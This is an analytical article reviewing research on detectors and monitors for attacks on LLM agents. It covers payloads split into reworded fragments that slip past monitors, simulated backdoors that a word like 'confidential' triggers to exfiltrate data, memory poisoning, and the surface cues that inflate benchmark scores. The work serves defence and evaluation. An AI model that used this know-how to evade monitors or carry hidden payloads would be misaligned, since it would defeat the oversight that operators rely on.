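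Some evidence suggests that the agents would have carried the plain words as passively as they carried the ciphertext. Hu and Wang, who also co-wrote the main study, ran a related attack with three fragments on four language models, 50 times for each model and encoding. With no defence in place, the attack succeeded equally often with ciphertext and plain words on three of the models (58%, 76% and 100%). On the fourth, it succeeded 100% of the time with ciphertext and 98% with plain words. But the success rate on one model rose from 58% to 100% in a new set of runs under different conditions, so the figures are sensitive to the setup. They also don't show when the fragments arrive.

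A direct test would keep each run unchanged up to the first fragment, substitute the ordinary words, and let the agents continue from there. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reviews several methods of this kind. One of them, Causal Agent Replay, holds the recorded actions before a chosen step fixed and runs the agent forward from that step many times to get a distribution of outcomes. Its developers have validated it only on two synthetic models.

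The timing results on both versions of the corpus have a similar limitation, because the researchers read the alarms from finished logs and never stopped a live run. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures that involve no attacker, uses the same procedure and describes it as an offline proxy for monitoring. For this attack, offline and live results would probably differ little, since a run stopped before its memories reach the outside component cannot deliver the payload.

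### Detection with 1% false alarms

The most informative comparison repeats the earlier test of whole-run and single-observation detectors on the reworded runs. The detectors again raise false alarms on about 1% of the runs without fragments. The other percentages are shares of the successful attacks.

| Detector | Length available | Encrypted payload | Reworded payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run so far | yes | 99.3% | 65.2% |
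| Whole run so far | no | 99.5% | 44.4% |
| Single observation | yes | 100% | 77.8% |
| Single observation | no | 93.7% | 30.4% |

Withholding length from the whole-run detector did not reduce its performance on the encrypted data, but reduced it by 21 percentage points on the reworded data. For the single-observation detector, the reduction was 6 points on the encrypted data and 47 points on the reworded data.

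The table contains all four combinations of the two cues, so it allows a rough version of the iLOCO calculation that the separate feature sets did not. For the single-observation detector, losing length costs 6.3 points, losing the ciphertext's statistics costs 22.2, and losing both costs 69.6. The result is 6.3 + 22.2 − 69.6 = −41.1. For the whole-run detector it is −0.2 + 34.1 − 54.9 = −21.0. Both values are strongly negative, as one would expect of cues that can stand in for each other. (The analogy is loose, because the researchers removed one cue from the attack and the other from the detector.)

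At this false-alarm rate, however, only the ciphertext's character statistics are sufficient alone. The whole-run detector catches 99.5% of attacks when it has those statistics but not length, and misses about a third when it has length but no ciphertext. Fernandez Arias and colleagues nevertheless conclude that either cue alone is enough for an early warning.

Their conclusion rests on a different set of results, in which the detectors still catch between 98.6% and 100% of attacks after the rewriting. Those detectors learned from complete runs and raise an alarm when their score passes 0.5, regardless of the false-alarm rate. On the encrypted data, this threshold happened to be strict, with false alarms on only 0.4% of the runs without fragments. That rate may differ after retraining on a payload that is harder to tell from ordinary output, and the results at 0.5 on the reworded data don't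 include a false-alarm rate.

Both sets of figures could describe detectors of about the same quality. Suppose the scores of clean runs and attacks follow two bell curves of equal width, and a threshold with 1% false alarms catches 44.4% of attacks. To catch 98.6%, the operator would have to lower the threshold until it flagged about half of all clean runs. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and the two detectors were trained differently, so the actual false-alarm rate may be much lower. Until someone measures that rate, the figures at 1% false alarms are the better guide to what an operator could expect.

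### When the earlier steps help

After the rewriting, whether the earlier steps help depends on whether the detectors use length. Without length, the whole-run detector scored 14 points higher than the single-observation detector (44.4% against 30.4%), but with length it scored 12.6 points lower. The whole run includes the latest observation, so the whole-run detector had all the information the other had, and its worse result must come from how it summarises the run or how it learned.

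An invented example shows why earlier steps should matter more when each fragment is inconspicuous. Suppose a run has four observations, each containing a fragment that raises some measurement by 1.5 standard deviations. A detector that checks each observation separately can allow only a 0.25% false-alarm rate per observation if it is to stay at 1% per run. It catches about 10% of fragments and 33% of runs. If a detector adds up the four measurements instead, the total shifts by 3 of its own standard deviations, because the signal grows fourfold while the noise only doubles. At the same false-alarm rate, this detector catches 75% of runs. If each fragment raised the measurement by 6 standard deviations, which is how strong a cue encrypted text was, both detectors would catch practically everything.

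Part of the advantage may also come from identifying the model and environment rather than from the fragments. Two of the five language models account for about five in six of the successful attacks in the database environment, while the successes in the API environment are spread more widely. A detector that can identify the model and environment from the earlier steps could give low scores to runs of the resistant models. Its permitted false alarms would then fall mainly among the runs where most of the successful attacks are. A single observation probably reveals little about the model, although it reveals much about the environment.

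Without length, the detectors had only several weak cues left. In Gradient Boosting, feature importance spread over what remained of the entropy signal, the shares of capitals and non-ASCII characters, and the ratio of distinct words to all words. Fernandez Arias and colleagues describe these as fingerprints of wordy prose, and they are surface cues, as ciphertext was. Another feature, which measures whether words that are rare in ordinary tool output recur in several steps, is closer to the structure of the attack because the attack spreads one payload over several observations. This feature kept some value without length, but it was too weak to detect the attack alone in an unfamiliar environment.

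### Later alarms

The timing results use the threshold of 0.5 and detectors trained on complete runs, so the caution above applies to their detection rates. They still show how the timing of the first alarm changes as the cues disappear.

| Detector | Payload | Attacks caught | Median step of first alarm | Median steps after first fragment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Boosting, no length | encrypted | 99.1% | 8 | 6 |
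| Gradient Boosting, with length | reworded | 100% | 7 | 6 |
| Gradient Boosting, no length | reworded | 98.6% | 12 | 10 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | reworded | 100% | 2 | 0 |

At this threshold, either ciphertext or length was enough to preserve the early warning. With the ciphertext removed, Gradient Boosting relied mainly on length, and the longest observation so far accounted for 58% of its feature importance, compared with 7% for the next feature. Each cue is strong enough for a few fragments to push the run's statistics over the threshold. With both cues removed, the median first alarm moved from step 7 to step 12 because the remaining cues are weaker and take longer to accumulate.

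Runs average 14 steps, so an alarm at step 12 comes close to the end. Only 22.3% of attacks triggered the alarm before the fourth and last fragment arrived, early enough to keep the payload from being completed. In nearly all the others, the agents already had the complete payload in memory when the alarm came. The defence then depends entirely on the operator's control of the handover.

The fine-tuned language model, which reads the raw text, typically flagged a run at the step where the first fragment appeared. A detector that raised alarms indiscriminately would often have done so before that step, so the model was probably responding to the coded words. The number of clean runs it would interrupt is again unknown.

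### Transfer between environments

Fernandez Arias and colleagues repeated the transfer test with Gradient Boosting on a balanced subset of the reworded runs, made up of 150 safe and 150 unsafe runs from each environment. A rule that flags every run has an F1 of 0.667 on such data, which is a useful baseline for the results.

| Test | F1 with length | F1 without length | F1 of flagging every run (calculated) |
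|---|---|---|---|
| Same environments | 0.920 | 0.861 | 0.667 |
| Trained on API, tested on database | 0.829 | 0.026 | 0.667 |
| Trained on database, tested on API | 0.690 | 0.663 | 0.667 |

From the API environment to the database system, the detector's performance depended entirely on length. Appended words make an observation longer in any environment, while the normal share of capitals or distinct words differs between tables and structured records. A detector that caught 2 of the 150 attacks with no false alarms would get an F1 of 0.026. In the opposite direction, the scores with and without length are similar, but both are close to the score for flagging everything, so neither is evidence that the detector worked in the API environment.

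The fine-tuned language model had an F1 of 0.895 on familiar environments, 0.457 from API to database and 0.247 from database to API. Fernandez Arias and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with the balanced results, because they come from the full corpus, where only about a fifth of runs are unsafe. F1 depends on how common attacks are, as *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) also shows. A detector that catches 80% of attacks and flags 10% of safe runs would have an F1 of 0.84 on balanced data but 0.69 on the full set of database runs, about one in six of which is unsafe. For the same reason, the F1 of 0.920 in the table, compared with 0.886 in the encrypted corpus, does not mean that rewording made the attack easier to detect.

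An F1 of 0.829 on balanced data would correspond to an F1 between 0.49 and 0.83 on the full set of database runs, depending on the recall and false-alarm rate that produced it. That whole range is above the fine-tuned model's 0.457. If the subset is representative, Gradient Boosting with length transferred better to the database system than the language model did, even though the language model could also see how long the observations were. The paper's finding that fine-tuning recovers part of the loss holds only in comparison with Gradient Boosting without length.

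The fine-tuned model's AUROC stayed high in the new environments, at 0.854 on the database runs and 0.936 on the API runs. On the API runs, it generally ranked unsafe runs above safe ones but failed to flag most of the successful attacks, so its F1 was only 0.247. A detector with recall r and false-alarm rate f cannot have an AUROC above 1 − f(1 − r). With about 247 unsafe runs among the 982 API runs, an AUROC of 0.936 and an F1 of 0.247 are possible together only if the model caught between 14% and 17% of the successful attacks and flagged fewer than 8% of the safe runs.

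Other detectors fail in the same way. In tests on harmful prompts, Luo and colleagues found that a change in the data made fixed thresholds unreliable before it worsened the ranking. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. When they set one detector's threshold for 5% false alarms on a curated set of harmless instructions, it flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model.

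Resetting the threshold does not guarantee good detection either. After Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated their detectors, some still missed most attacks of a particular type despite a high AUROC for that type. One of Hu and Wang's monitors had an AUROC of 0.874 but caught only 6% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate and 36% at a 10% false alarm rate.

### When a fragment looks like ordinary traffic

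Even the reworded fragments were noticeably longer than normal output and had an unusual style. Hu and Wang examined what happens as such differences disappear. They distinguish attacks that are merely split into fragments from those whose fragments each look harmless to the monitor. A monitor that checks one message at a time can do well against the first kind and still have no defence against the second.

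They also prove a limit for any such monitor. Let P be the distribution of what the monitor sees in harmless traffic and Q the distribution of what it sees in attack fragments. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. "The monitor raises an alarm" is one such event, so

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q).

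If the distance is 0.1, a monitor restricted to this view can catch at most 11% of fragments at a 1% false alarm rate, however large or well trained it is. Checking many messages and raising an alarm if any looks suspicious does not solve the problem, because the false alarms add up too. With 14 independent checks, keeping the false alarm rate to 1% per run allows about 0.07% per check.

The argument also works in reverse, for whole runs as well as fragments. The single-observation detector with length caught 77.8% of reworded attacks with 1% false alarms, so the attacked and clean runs must have been at least 0.77 apart in what it measured. Without length, it caught 30.4%, so they were at least 0.29 apart. Rewording the payload therefore still left a substantial difference between attacked and clean runs, and 30.4% is not a floor for detectors of this kind.

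In Hu and Wang's testbed, a monitor that read one fragment at a time had an AUROC of 0.86 to 1.00 when the encoding stood out, but about 0.60 when the fragments read like normal sentences. The monitor then caught 2% to 3% of attacks, and raising the permitted false-alarm rate from 1% to 10% hardly helped. A trained prompt-injection detector from another benchmark, AgentDojo, kept an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 when the attack was only split into fragments, but dropped to about 0.50 when each fragment also looked harmless.

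Reading more of the run did not solve this. A monitor that saw all the fragments together but could not decode them blocked none of 50 attacks, and the AgentDojo detector blocked 10 when it read the full trace. A monitor that knew the encoding and inspected the decoded program blocked all 50. Hu and Wang treat this last monitor as an upper limit rather than a practical defence, since a real defender would not know the encoding. On AgentDojo, simply joining the fragments left the AUROC at about 0.50, but scoring whether they could be grouped and ordered into one object raised it to 1.00.

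These results fit the modest gain from including earlier steps in the main study. The whole-run detector there added up weak cues from several fragments without reading the program they encoded, so it gains nothing when the fragments contain no such cues. Even a monitor that does pick up signs of a program can be relying on another surface cue. Hu and Wang tested one that looked for code-like structure in the combined text, and it usually rated harmless programming work as more suspicious than the attacks (AUROC 0.090).

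## A detector trained on one language model and tested on five others

Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained on pooled runs from all five of their agent models, so their results don't show how a detector would perform on a model it had not seen. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tested this with six models: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek Chat V3.1. Detectors trained on traces from one model were 92.7% accurate on new traces from the same model, but 49.2% on traces from the other five. Half of the traces were harmless, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

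The data consist of 1,198 traces, about 200 per model, from tasks in web research, data analysis, coding and planning. Half contain one of two kinds of simulated backdoor. In the first, Sanna put three to five examples of data theft into the agent's instructions to simulate poisoned training data. A phrase such as "confidential" in the user's request then triggered the theft. In the second, compromised tools copied the data they handled to a simulated outside server before returning their normal results.

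The detector uses 51 measurements of the agent's behaviour, not the text of its traces. The measurements cover timing, the sequence of actions, tool use, and data flow (mainly the sizes of inputs and outputs). For each model, Sanna trained a Random Forest on 160 traces, then tested it without retraining on 40 other traces from each of the six models. This gave 6 same-model results and 30 cross-model results.

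When detectors were tested on the same model they were trained on, accuracy ranged from 82% for GPT-5.1 to 100% for Llama 4 Maverick. The best result across models was 54.0%, for a detector trained on GPT-OSS and tested on GPT-5.1. Sanna suggests that models from one provider may share some habits, but 54% is well within the range of chance.

The cross-model results are closer to 50% than random guessing would make them. If a detector guessed separately on each of 40 traces, its accuracy would vary by about 8 percentage points from test to test, and the best of 30 such results should reach about 65% by luck. The real test sets may have been larger, since an accuracy of 54.0% is impossible with 40 traces, but even with 200 traces the best result should reach about 57%. A detector that gives nearly every trace from an unfamiliar model the same label would also score close to 50%, with much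 less scatter. If that happened, the detectors may still have ranked backdoored traces above harmless ones to some extent, but with the threshold in the wrong place, as Gradient Boosting did when it moved from the API environment to the database. A cross-model AUROC would distinguish this from guessing, but Sanna does not report one.

### Which features vary between models

Sanna attributes the failure to features that take different values on different models, and measures this with the coefficient of variation,

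CV = σ / μ,

where μ is a feature's mean across the six models and σ is its standard deviation across them. A CV of 0.8 means that the standard deviation is 80% of the mean.

| Type of feature | Number | CV below 0.2 | CV from 0.2 to 0.8 | CV of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sequence of actions | 15 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Tool use | 12 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Data flow | 14 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

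Sanna concludes that timing is the main cause of the failure because half of the timing features vary strongly and none of the sequence features do. This evidence is indirect. The two most variable features that the paper names are not timing features. One counts mentions of sensitive data (coefficient of variation 0.918) and the other measures the spread of output sizes (0.896). Sanna also lists the feature that best separates backdoored from harmless traces on each model, and it is a timing feature only for Grok. A more direct test would be to retrain the detector without the ten timing features and check whether it does better on other models, but the paper does not include this experiment.

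A high CV also doesn't make a feature useless. Suppose the average delay between steps is 2 seconds in harmless traces and 1 second in backdoored traces on one model, and 10 and 5 seconds on another. The two models' averages are 1.5 and 7.5 seconds, which gives a CV of 0.67. A detector that learned on the first model to flag delays below 1.5 seconds would flag nothing on the second, so its accuracy there would be 50%. But the backdoor halves the delay on both models, so dividing each delay by the model's average delay in harmless traces would make the detector work on both. This would require only harmless traces from the new model.

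A feature with a low CV isn't necessarily useful, either. Four features have a CV of 0.000: the spread of input sizes, two measures of how steps depend on each other, and whether the trace contains a burst of activity. Six different language models would be unlikely to produce identical averages on a feature that responded to their behaviour. The most likely explanation is that each of these features has the same value in every trace, perhaps zero, in which case it is stable only because it carries no information.

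A feature with a CV of zero could in principle be a perfect cue, but the cross-model accuracy of 49.2% rules out any such cue here. If bursts, for example, had occurred in every backdoored trace and no harmless one on all six models, a forest trained on any one model would have learned to use them and would have worked on the other five. Sanna also says that the stable features discriminate too weakly to detect the backdoors alone.

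### Remedies that need traces from every model

Sanna tried three ways of covering all six models.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model's detector, tested on the same model | 92.7% |
| One model's detector, tested on the other models | 49.2% |
| Majority vote of the six detectors | 62.8% |
| One detector trained on traces from all six models | 89.8% |
| The same, with the model's identity as a 52nd feature | 90.6% |

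The majority vote performs about as well as one would expect if one detector were right 92.7% of the time and the other five guessed at random. Such a vote would be right about 63% of the time if ties were broken at random, because the five guessing detectors can outvote the accurate one.

Sanna recommends the last method, which the paper calls model-aware detection, but almost all of its advantage comes from pooling the training data. Pooling raises accuracy from 49.2% to 89.8%, and adding the model's identity raises it by another 0.8 points, or about two traces out of 240. One reason may be that the other 51 features already indicate which model produced a trace. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise which of 14 models was operating a web browser, using only the timing and type of its actions. Their average F1 was between 0.73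 and 0.79, depending on the dataset, compared with about 0.07 for guessing.

Sanna describes the 90.6% as "universal" accuracy and reports no gap between same-model and cross-model performance. But Sanna trained both successful detectors on traces from every model used to test them, so the tests could not measure performance on an unseen model. The results show that one detector can work on six models included in its training. Sanna could have tested whether training on several models helps with a new one by holding out each model in turn, which would have required no new data.

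As the paper acknowledges, model-aware detection can't protect a new model until the operator has collected traces from it, and Sanna suggests at least 100. A probe is tied even more closely to one model, because it reads that model's internal activations. The identity feature might even make detection worse on a new model, because its value would be one that never occurred in training. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports a similar problem with tool names. One detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7% when every tool name was replaced with an "unknown tool" marker that had not appeared in its training data. Hiding a random fifth of the names during training kept the rate at 7% or below. The same precaution could be tried with the model's identity.

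### What the simulation puts into the traces

Sanna checked each backdoored trace by hand and required at least two of its features to be more than one standard deviation from the harmless average. This rule favours attacks with cues, because it excludes any that did not affect the 51 features. As stated, however, it probably excluded very little, because if the features roughly follow bell curves, an ordinary harmless trace would be that far from the average on about 16 of the 51.

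The way Sanna built the attacks probably matters more. The compromised tools sent data to a simulated server before answering, and the longest step in these traces took 12.3 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds in harmless ones. That delay is specific to this implementation, and a tool that copied the data after answering might not cause it. Words like "confidential" triggered the other backdoor, and one of the detector's 51 features counts sensitive keywords, so in some traces it may have detected the trigger instead of the theft.

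The high same-model accuracy is hard to explain. The best single feature on each model separates the two kinds of trace only weakly, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages, in standard deviations) of 0.18 to 0.33. Sanna explains that the detectors combine many weak signals. But even if all 51 features were independent and as strong as Llama 4's best one, with a d of 0.325, adding them up would give about 88% accuracy under the usual bell-curve assumptions, while the Llama 4 detector scored 100%. A Random Forest can also use patterns that don't show up in averages, such as exact values or particular combinations, and some of these could be by-products of the simulation.

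The small effect sizes also fit poorly with other figures in the paper. In the first kind of attack, agents read 12.3 files on average, compared with 2.1 in harmless traces. For this difference to have a d below 0.33, the standard deviation of the number of files would have to be larger than either average. Anyone with the traces could check this. According to the preprint, they have been released, but the journal version of the paper by Sanna offers them on request.

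Sanna also notes that the attacks were not designed to evade detection, and that an attacker who knew the features could imitate normal timing. When Abbasi and colleagues lengthened the tool observations that carried an injection in a different dataset, a simple classifier's detection rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, which gives an idea of how much evasion can matter. They did not check whether the lengthened injections would still have worked on the agents.

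### Slow models and slow servers

Another problem with timing is that a long delay between steps may reflect a busy server or a slow connection rather than the model. Sanna reached all six models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to different providers. A detector that relies on timing could therefore fail on the same model after a change of provider or at a busier time of day. Sanna acknowledges this problem and suggests running all the models on identical hardware.

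Lugoloobi and colleagues ran part of that experiment. They served three open-weight models with two different inference engines (the software that runs a model on a server), trained their classifiers on traces from one engine and tested them on the other. F1 was 0.83 to 0.84, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 when the training data included both engines. Without any timing features, it was still 0.70 to 0.73. Evidently, some differences between models in timing and other behaviour persist when the serving software changes, although the software affects the traces too. The experiment did not vary the hardware or the servers' location, which could have larger effects on timing.

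Changing the harness, the program that connects the model to its browser or tools, reduced performance far more. Classifiers trained on one harness and tested on another scored between 0.10 and 0.21, compared with 0.17 for guessing among six models. These classifiers identify models rather than attacks, but a detector that relies on similar features could fail when the harness changes, even if the model stays the same.

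### Later studies with an unseen model

Later studies have also tested detectors on agents running on language models left out of the detector's training data, but they use different attacks and features, so none is a direct replication. Their results range from near-perfect transfer to no transfer.

Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied attacks that plant an instruction or address in an agent's long-term memory. Leong held out each of nine models in turn and trained a Random Forest on the other eight. The AUROC was 1.000 for six of the nine held-out models. In these attacks, the agent can get the attacker's address only by calling a memory tool, so every model, however fast or verbose, has to read from memory before it sends anything.

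However, the same order of steps is common in harmless work. The Random Forest had to separate successful attacks from failed ones, not attacks from ordinary use. Leong found the sequence in 25% to 58% of harmless sessions, depending on the model. If 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 4% of the alarms triggered by the sequence would be real. Leong now describes the sequence as a precondition of the attack, not a sign of malice, and has withdrawn an earlier recommendation to use it as a first filter. The classifier's cross-validated scores also deserve little weight, because the traces contain only 22 distinct combinations of feature values and a lookup table does as well as the forest.

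Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, report almost the opposite of Sanna's result. They trained a Random Forest on the behaviour of GPT models under prompt injection, and it reached an F1 of 0.99 on Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. They labelled a run as an attack if it set off a trap in the agent's tools, such as a decoy tool that no legitimate task would need or a list of approved payment recipients. The F1 therefore measures how well the classifier predicts whether a run sets off a trap, and the traps are the same for every model. On Llama 3.3, the traps went off in 25.8% of attacked runs, although only 1.8% of attacks succeeded when no defence was in place.

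A study of ordinary task failure gives an intermediate result. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, predicted whether an agent would complete its task from the content of its actions and observations, without using timing. When trained on one other model, their system had an average AUROC of 0.795. Adding a second model raised this to 0.835, close to the roughly 0.86 it reached when the training data included the model under test. This supports the idea that training on a variety of models helps a detector work on a new one, which Sanna did not test with pooled detectors. But the system also received eight labelled runs of each new task, four successes and four failures, and an operator trying to detect attacks would rarely have four known examples to supply.

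Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift, whose traces all come from one Llama model, and tested them on AgentDojo runs by five other models. AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.52. The tools, tasks, attacks and labels changed along with the model, so the drop can't be attributed to the change of model alone. On the same runs, a language model prompted to judge whether each action served the user's request had an AUROC of 0.93. This model was not trained on either dataset and was given neither timing nor tool observations.

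### How many alarms would be real

Even on familiar models, the pooled detector with model identity would produce mostly false alarms. Sanna imagines a company with 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which 1%, or 100, are backdoored. The detector's recall is 93.0% and its precision on the balanced test data is 92.9%, which together imply a false-alarm rate of about 7.1%. It would catch 93 of the 100 backdoored sessions and flag about 703 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real would be

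93 / (93 + 703) = 0.117,

or about one in nine.

This may be too favourable. On balanced data, a recall of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 7.1% would give an accuracy of 93%, but Sanna reports 90.6%. If the reported accuracy and recall are both right, the false-alarm rate must be 11.8%, and only about one alarm in fourteen would be real.

Abbasi and colleagues found the same effect in a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be real. That figure rose to 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and fell to 3.9% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data, and none varied that share.

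Sanna advises flagging only the traces that the detector scores with high confidence and having analysts review them. For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 7.1% to 0.9%. The paper's test sets contain about 120 harmless traces, too few to confirm a rate that low. Even if a stricter threshold produced no false alarms on them, the true rate could be as high as 2.5%.

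## Markers, tool names and command length in agent-safety test data

Cues also get into the public datasets that researchers use to compare detectors, where they can unintentionally raise scores. Demirkiran and Ernstberger audited three sets of agent traces for such cues. The detectors here are guards, which read an agent's next tool call before it runs and allow or block it. The audit distinguishes three claims: a cue predicts the labels in a dataset, a guard's decisions correlate with the cue, and a guard's decisions change when only the cue changes.

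### One cue at three levels of evidence

AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, encloses its injected text in a pair of tags containing the word "INFORMATION". *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) splits AgentDojo traces into 1,220 single steps and labels the tool call proposed at each step as safe (868) or unsafe (352). The tags appear in the history of every unsafe step and of 321 safe steps, where the agent had read an injection but its next call was harmless.

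The tags predict the labels in the dataset, whether or not any guard reads them. A rule that flags every step with tags in its history catches all the unsafe calls, with a false-alarm rate of 37% and an F1 of 0.687.

The second level compares a guard's decisions on steps with and without the cue, ideally among steps with the same label:

P(block | cue present) − P(block | cue absent).

Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted to act as a guard, blocked 239 of the 321 safe steps with tags and 2 of the 547 without, a difference of 74 percentage points. But the steps with tags also contain an injection, so a guard that reacted only to the injected sentence would show a similar difference.

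For the third level, the researchers edit the cue in each step, keep everything else the same, and average the change in blocking over n steps:

Δ = (1/n) Σ [P(block | step i, edited) − P(block | step i, original)].

Both versions of a step contain the same request, injected text and proposed call, so any difference in blocking beyond random variation must come from the edit. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded the tags, Haiku's blocking rate fell by 8.33 points. Only this kind of comparison can show that a guard depends on the cue, because a correlation between tags and blocking isn't enough. GPT-5.6 Luna blocked safe steps with tags 10.48 points more often than safe steps without them, yet rewording the tags changed its blocking rate by 0.00 points.

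Even the third level doesn't prove that the guard is wrong, because a good guard should respond if the edit changes something that matters to safety.

### Short commands in LinuxArena

LinuxArena is a collection of live software environments in which some agents do honest work and others also pursue a harmful side task. Its public sample contains duplicates of traces that several monitors have read. After removing the duplicates, Demirkiran and Ernstberger had 576 traces with shell commands, 176 of them attacks. Ranking these traces by average command length, shortest first, gave an AUROC of 0.910 (95% interval 0.873 to 0.941). A classifier trained on short character sequences and tested on environments absent from its training data did only slightly better, at 0.934.

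Command length may predict the label partly because the attacks and the honest traces had different authors. In the part of the sample that a single monitor had scored, people wrote the attacks and Claude Opus generated the honest traces. The attacks average about 12 actions and the honest traces about 62, and the number of actions predicts the label better than command length does (AUROC 0.947 against 0.905). But authorship can't be the whole explanation, because command length still reached an AUROC of 0.943 on traces that all came from Haiku.

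LinuxArena's own monitor, a Claude Opus 4.6 model that reads the tool calls, was not necessarily measuring length. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared only traces with commands of similar length, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.607 for length. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor caught 42.9% of the attacks and length 22.9%. They conclude that the two kinds of trace are easy to separate because of how they were collected, but do not claim that the benchmark is invalid.

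### Tool names that stop working in a new domain

The 1,220 AgentDojo steps use 51 tools, 40 of which each have the same label every time they appear. Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a lookup table that predicts a step's label from the tool's usual label, without using the request, the history or the arguments of the call. It scored an F1 of 0.901 in five-fold cross-validation that mixed the four task domains but kept all steps of one interaction (one user request and the agent's work on it) in the same fold. TS-Guard, a guard model that Mou and colleagues trained to judge single tool calls, scored 0.862 on these steps, the highest of the eight models in their comparison. The table had the advantage of being built from this dataset's labels, whereas TS-Guard was trained on other data.

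When Demirkiran and Ernstberger held out one domain at a time, the table's F1 fell to 0.495, close to the 0.448 from flagging every step in the dataset. For 1,009 of the steps, the tool's name did not occur in the other three domains, so the table labelled them safe by default and missed all 209 unsafe calls among them. On the 211 steps with familiar names, it flagged 201, including 64 that were safe. Its F1 on those 211 steps was 0.797, slightly below the 0.808 from flagging all of them.

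A guard with a high score on mixed domains might therefore have learned tool names, but the lookup doesn't prove that any guard did. One check suggests that TS-Guard uses more than the name. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found 16 groups of steps, derived from another benchmark called AgentHarm, in which the same call with the same arguments is labelled safe in some contexts and unsafe in others. TS-Guard's average risk score was 0.922 in the unsafe contexts and 0.413 in the safe ones, whereas a lookup table would have given both the same score.

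Performance can fall in the same way between benchmarks. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested their detector on six agent-trace benchmarks. Its average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 for safe and unsafe traces) was 86.2% when it was trained on all six, but 65.7% when the benchmark under test was left out of training.

### Fictional users who reveal the label

Pinjari and Saint-Germain found a stronger leak in AgentDrift, their synthetic dataset mentioned earlier. Every trace has a fictional user with an employer and a few contacts. They built a predictor that looks up this set of names in the training data and answers with the category it most often appears in. It was 86.1% accurate on the test set, compared with 55.8% for always answering "no attack".

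The cause was an accident of scheduling. In each domain, six jobs generated the different categories of trace, such as ordinary work, successful attacks and failed attacks. In banking, web, coding and medicine, jobs that started at the same time each invented their own users, so most users appeared in only one category. The lookup was 93.3% to 98.2% accurate in these domains. In the email domain, the jobs happened to share one set of users, and accuracy was 47.7%, worse than always answering "no attack". The email domain therefore serves as a control, showing that the lookup fails when users don't indicate the category.

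Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend replacing the names with placeholders or keeping the test users out of the training data. Holding out tasks is not enough, because the same users appear in many tasks. *DriftNet* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.983 for a detector trained on AgentDrift and tested on unfamiliar tasks. The more the detector could rely on the names, the less that score shows about its ability to detect injections.

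AgentDrift also contains simpler cues. One invented web domain appears in 28.9% of the injected observations, so a detector could memorise it. At least one of 26 suspicious keywords occurs in 71.0% of successful attacks, but the rate is higher, at 97.3%, in the harmless traces that the makers wrote to look suspicious.

To test whether shortcuts could solve the dataset, Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a classifier on six crude features, such as keyword counts and whether the agent wrote to an outside address. Its F1 was only 0.647, which they take as evidence that detection requires more than surface cues. But the low score is weak evidence about cues the features don't measure, and they left out the users' names, so the test could not have exposed the largest leak. Abbasi and colleagues describe the same dataset as nearly separable by surface content.

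### Counting steps or counting interactions

Scores on a dataset can also mislead because of how they count cases. The AgentHarm data contain 731 steps from 197 interactions, some of which involve users asking an agent for harmful multi-step tasks. The 72 harmful interactions average 7.29 steps each, while the 125 harmless ones average 1.65. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger switched from counting every step equally to counting every interaction equally, TS-Guard's F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.719, while its balanced accuracy rose from 0.754 to 0.776. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that the guard allows.

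In this invented example, both happen at once. Suppose a guard flags all 16 steps of two harmful interactions with eight steps each. There are also four harmless interactions, one with three steps and three with a single step. The guard wrongly flags all three steps of the long one and one of the single-step interactions. That is 4 false alarms in 6 harmless steps, or 2 in 4 harmless interactions.

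| Guard | Counted equally | Share unsafe | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy | F1 of always answering "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | steps | 73% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Invented example | interactions | 33% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| TS-Guard | steps | 72% | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.902 | 0.754 | 0.836 |
| TS-Guard | interactions | 37% | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.719 | 0.776 | 0.535 |

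TS-Guard's recall and false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from its published accuracy and balanced accuracy. They hardly change with the weighting. F1 falls because it depends on the share of unsafe cases, which drops from 72% to 37%. Balanced accuracy rises because false alarms are somewhat more common in the longer harmless interactions, which lose their extra weight.

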